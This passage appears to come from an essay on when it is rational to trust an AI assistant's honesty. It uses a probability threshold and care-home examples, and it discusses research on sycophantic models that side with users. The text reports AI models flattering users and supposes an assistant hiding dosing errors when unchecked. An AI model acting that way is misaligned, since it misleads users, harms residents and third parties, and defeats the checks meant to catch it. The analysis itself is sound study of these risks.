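Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it is inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and also to trust it. Their own example, AlphaGo, suggests otherwise, because one can predict what conduct will aim at without predicting the conduct itself. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know what move it will make next, but they can be fairly sure that the move will be an attempt to win. Likewise, the parent can't predict what her child will do at a sealed mailbox, but she expects him to keep the letter safe.

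A prediction of that kind is a claim about a disposition, so anyone who gives the assistant an open-ended job is relying on some view of its dispositions, even if she never calls it honest. Her view can be much more modest than Aristotle's. She has to think the assistant steadily tends to respond when someone is about to be misled or hurt, but she needn't think it has fitting feelings or loves truth for its own sake. That tendency is close to the moral competence that Haas and colleagues want to test for. According to UAB Reporter, they think proof of such competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform well morally "at scale".

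Formosa and Ryan go further, saying that people can trust machines in something like the way they trust friends, by understanding the principles the machines act on. They point out that people already blame robots, and infer that people can feel let down by them. But people also get angry at cars that won't start. Feeling let down by a machine shows that a person trusted it, but it doesn't show whether the machine had any regard for that person.

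### How sure one has to be

Suppose that relying on the assistant brings a benefit *B* if it has the disposition the job requires, and a loss *L* if it doesn't, both compared with doing the job without it. If *p* is the probability that it has the disposition, relying on it pays on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

If the benefit and the loss are equal, the probability has to exceed 0.5. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, it has to exceed 0.99. The table applies the formula to three uses of the same assistant. (The numbers are illustrative.)

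| Use | Benefit | Loss | Rely if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a condolence letter | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Advising on a family dispute | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Acting unsupervised on medical records | 1 | 99 | 0.99 |

The manager asks for a draft letter to the husband of a resident who has died. She knew the woman and will read the draft before signing it, so if it is cold or clumsy, she loses only a few minutes. As with Aristotle's crafts, she needs a good product, and her own acceptance of the letter is nearly all the evidence she needs. The husband will rely on her sympathy rather than the assistant's. If she started signing these letters unread, the possible loss would rise, and so would the threshold for evidence.

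A nurse then asks the assistant who is right in a quarrel with her sister about their father's care. She also reads every word, but this protects her much less, because she may well like the bad advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model set either to take their side or not to. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

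In the 2026 *Science* version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Newer models may be less agreeable, but their users probably enjoy agreement just as much.

In a case like this, acceptance can be evidence against the advice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the nurse would accept 80% of honest advice and 88% of flattery. Her acceptance then lowers the probability that the advice was honest from 0.50 to about 0.48, just below the threshold. She could learn more by describing the quarrel again from her sister's side and seeing whether the assistant changes its verdict.

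The third job is to correct medical records overnight with nobody checking. On the earlier invented figures, a home that started at a probability of 0.50 would need about 85 independent acceptances to reach 0.99, or four independent passes on the better test, and evaluators who all read the same logs are far from independent.

The home might do better to reduce the possible loss. If a pharmacist reviewed the changes each morning and prevented 90% of the harm, the threshold would fall to about 0.91. If she prevented 99%, it would fall to about 0.50, or only to 0.75 if her time used up half the benefit. The home could then use the assistant without being nearly certain of its honesty, because it would be relying mainly on the pharmacist.

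The formula treats the disposition as either present or absent, but an assistant may be honest about doses and evasive about staffing. The home therefore has to estimate the probability that the assistant will be honest in the situations the job will involve. An honest assistant can also misread a decimal point, so *B* has to be the average benefit after accounting for honest mistakes.

People seem to become more cautious when an AI gets more control. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 adults in the US and the UK how three AI advisers handled everyday dilemmas, then asked which, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser, and in 38% of choices about letting one act on the same six tasks. They refused a draft in 27% of choices, more often than they refused advice, even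 though they could have edited the draft. The drafts were for different tasks, which may explain the difference, or people may want to write to their friends themselves.

Participants refused to let an adviser act in 40% of choices when the task affected other people, such as job applicants, and in 37% when it was a personal matter like an apology. The tasks were hypothetical, but the small gap suggests that users may not give much weight to what strangers stand to lose.

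### Whose acceptance counts

The nurse's threshold of 0.50 counted only her own loss. If bad advice would also cause her sister a loss twice as large as her own, the total loss is 3 and the threshold rises to 0.75. The sister never uses the assistant, so she can't rate its replies. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, so a user might not be reminded to consider that person.

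Most residents of the care home are in the sister's position. The manager may gain from faster records while the residents bear nearly all the risk of a wrong dose, so her satisfaction can't substitute for theirs. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make a related distinction between acceptance and acceptability. The public may accept phones that track people's movements, but that doesn't make the tracking acceptable.

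When evaluators disagree, it helps to ask what each of them can know and what each of them wants. The pharmacist can best judge whether the report gave the right dose, and the daughter whether the message to her was clear and bearable. The manager wanted no incidents on file, so her agreement that an unwelcome report was fair gives the home better evidence than her praise for a quiet night would.

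Cultural differences are harder to deal with. Suppose some families expect staff to tell a resident bad news directly, while others expect them to speak to the eldest child first. A panel drawn from either group might call the other's practice dishonest or cruel. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models' moral evaluations with people's. The models' evaluations matched people's where people largely agreed, but failed to capture the range of opinion where people were divided, and they reflected a narrower set of values. An assistant could therefore earn a high average rating on easy cases while serving some families badly on contested ones.

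If the night staff suspect that the assistant hides late doses, someone has to check the records. But if they think it should speak to colleagues before naming them, the care home can hear the arguments, make a rule and put it in the assistant's instructions. Formosa and Ryan point out that people often have to act despite moral disagreement, and that it is a separate question whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a machine's moral settings. Residents and their relatives should also have a say, since they have the most to lose.

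It would also help to report acceptance separately for each group, because a high overall figure can hide rejection by an entire group, such as people who work nights.

### Two ways of being wrong

If the home wrongly believes the assistant is honest, it may cancel the pharmacist's morning review, and nobody will then be looking for the errors the assistant hides. Baier describes this as the special risk of trust, since the person who trusts is vulnerable to harm she hasn't noticed yet. When the harm is discovered, people may blame the wrong party. Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people treat robots as morally responsible even when the robots clearly aren't, which can divert blame from the developers and owners.

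Myra Cheng, the lead researcher on the sycophancy study, worries in a Stanford article (2026) that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. For example, the nurse who takes the assistant for a wise friend may never have the awkward conversation with her sister.

Denying that an honest assistant is honest can also do harm. A manager who dismisses everything the assistant writes as mere word prediction may ignore a true report of an overdose. The home may pay for checks it doesn't need, or go back to a method that misses more errors. A vendor that sees no honesty worth preserving may train it away by rewarding speed. And if moral agency requires feeling, as Véliz argues, an assistant with the honesty of a moral agent would also be able to suffer, so the people who denied its honesty might be mistreating it.

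For the medical records, false credit is usually the worse error, which is why the threshold is so high. But the harm from false denial is easier to overlook, because nobody files an incident report about an error that a rejected assistant would have caught. A home can limit both errors by starting with close checks and relaxing them as evidence comes in, but it has to collect that evidence or the checks will become permanent.

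### What a developer can claim from ratings

Suppose 400 care workers read the assistant's replies in 60 dosing-error cases and accept 92% of the replies as honest. The vendor can properly publish that figure if it also says who the raters were, what they saw, which version they judged, and whether it had trained that version on similar ratings. It can add that similar staff will probably accept the assistant's replies as honest in similar cases.

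The raters saw only replies they were asked to judge, so their ratings can't support a claim that the assistant is honest or that it will report errors when nobody is looking. Nor do they support calling it morally competent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* holds that current models lack moral competence if the term implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Haas and colleagues use the term more narrowly, but the ratings don't establish competence in their sense either.

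Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would have the vendor call its product safe, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. To support calling it safe, the vendor would have to show how often the assistant fails at its intended work, how serious the failures are and how many the home's checks catch. Raters who never see the pharmacy's stock can't provide any of this evidence.

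For the condolence letters, ratings are close to the right evidence. If nine in ten managers who tried the assistant sent its draft with only small changes, the vendor can advertise that result without taking a view on the assistant's character.
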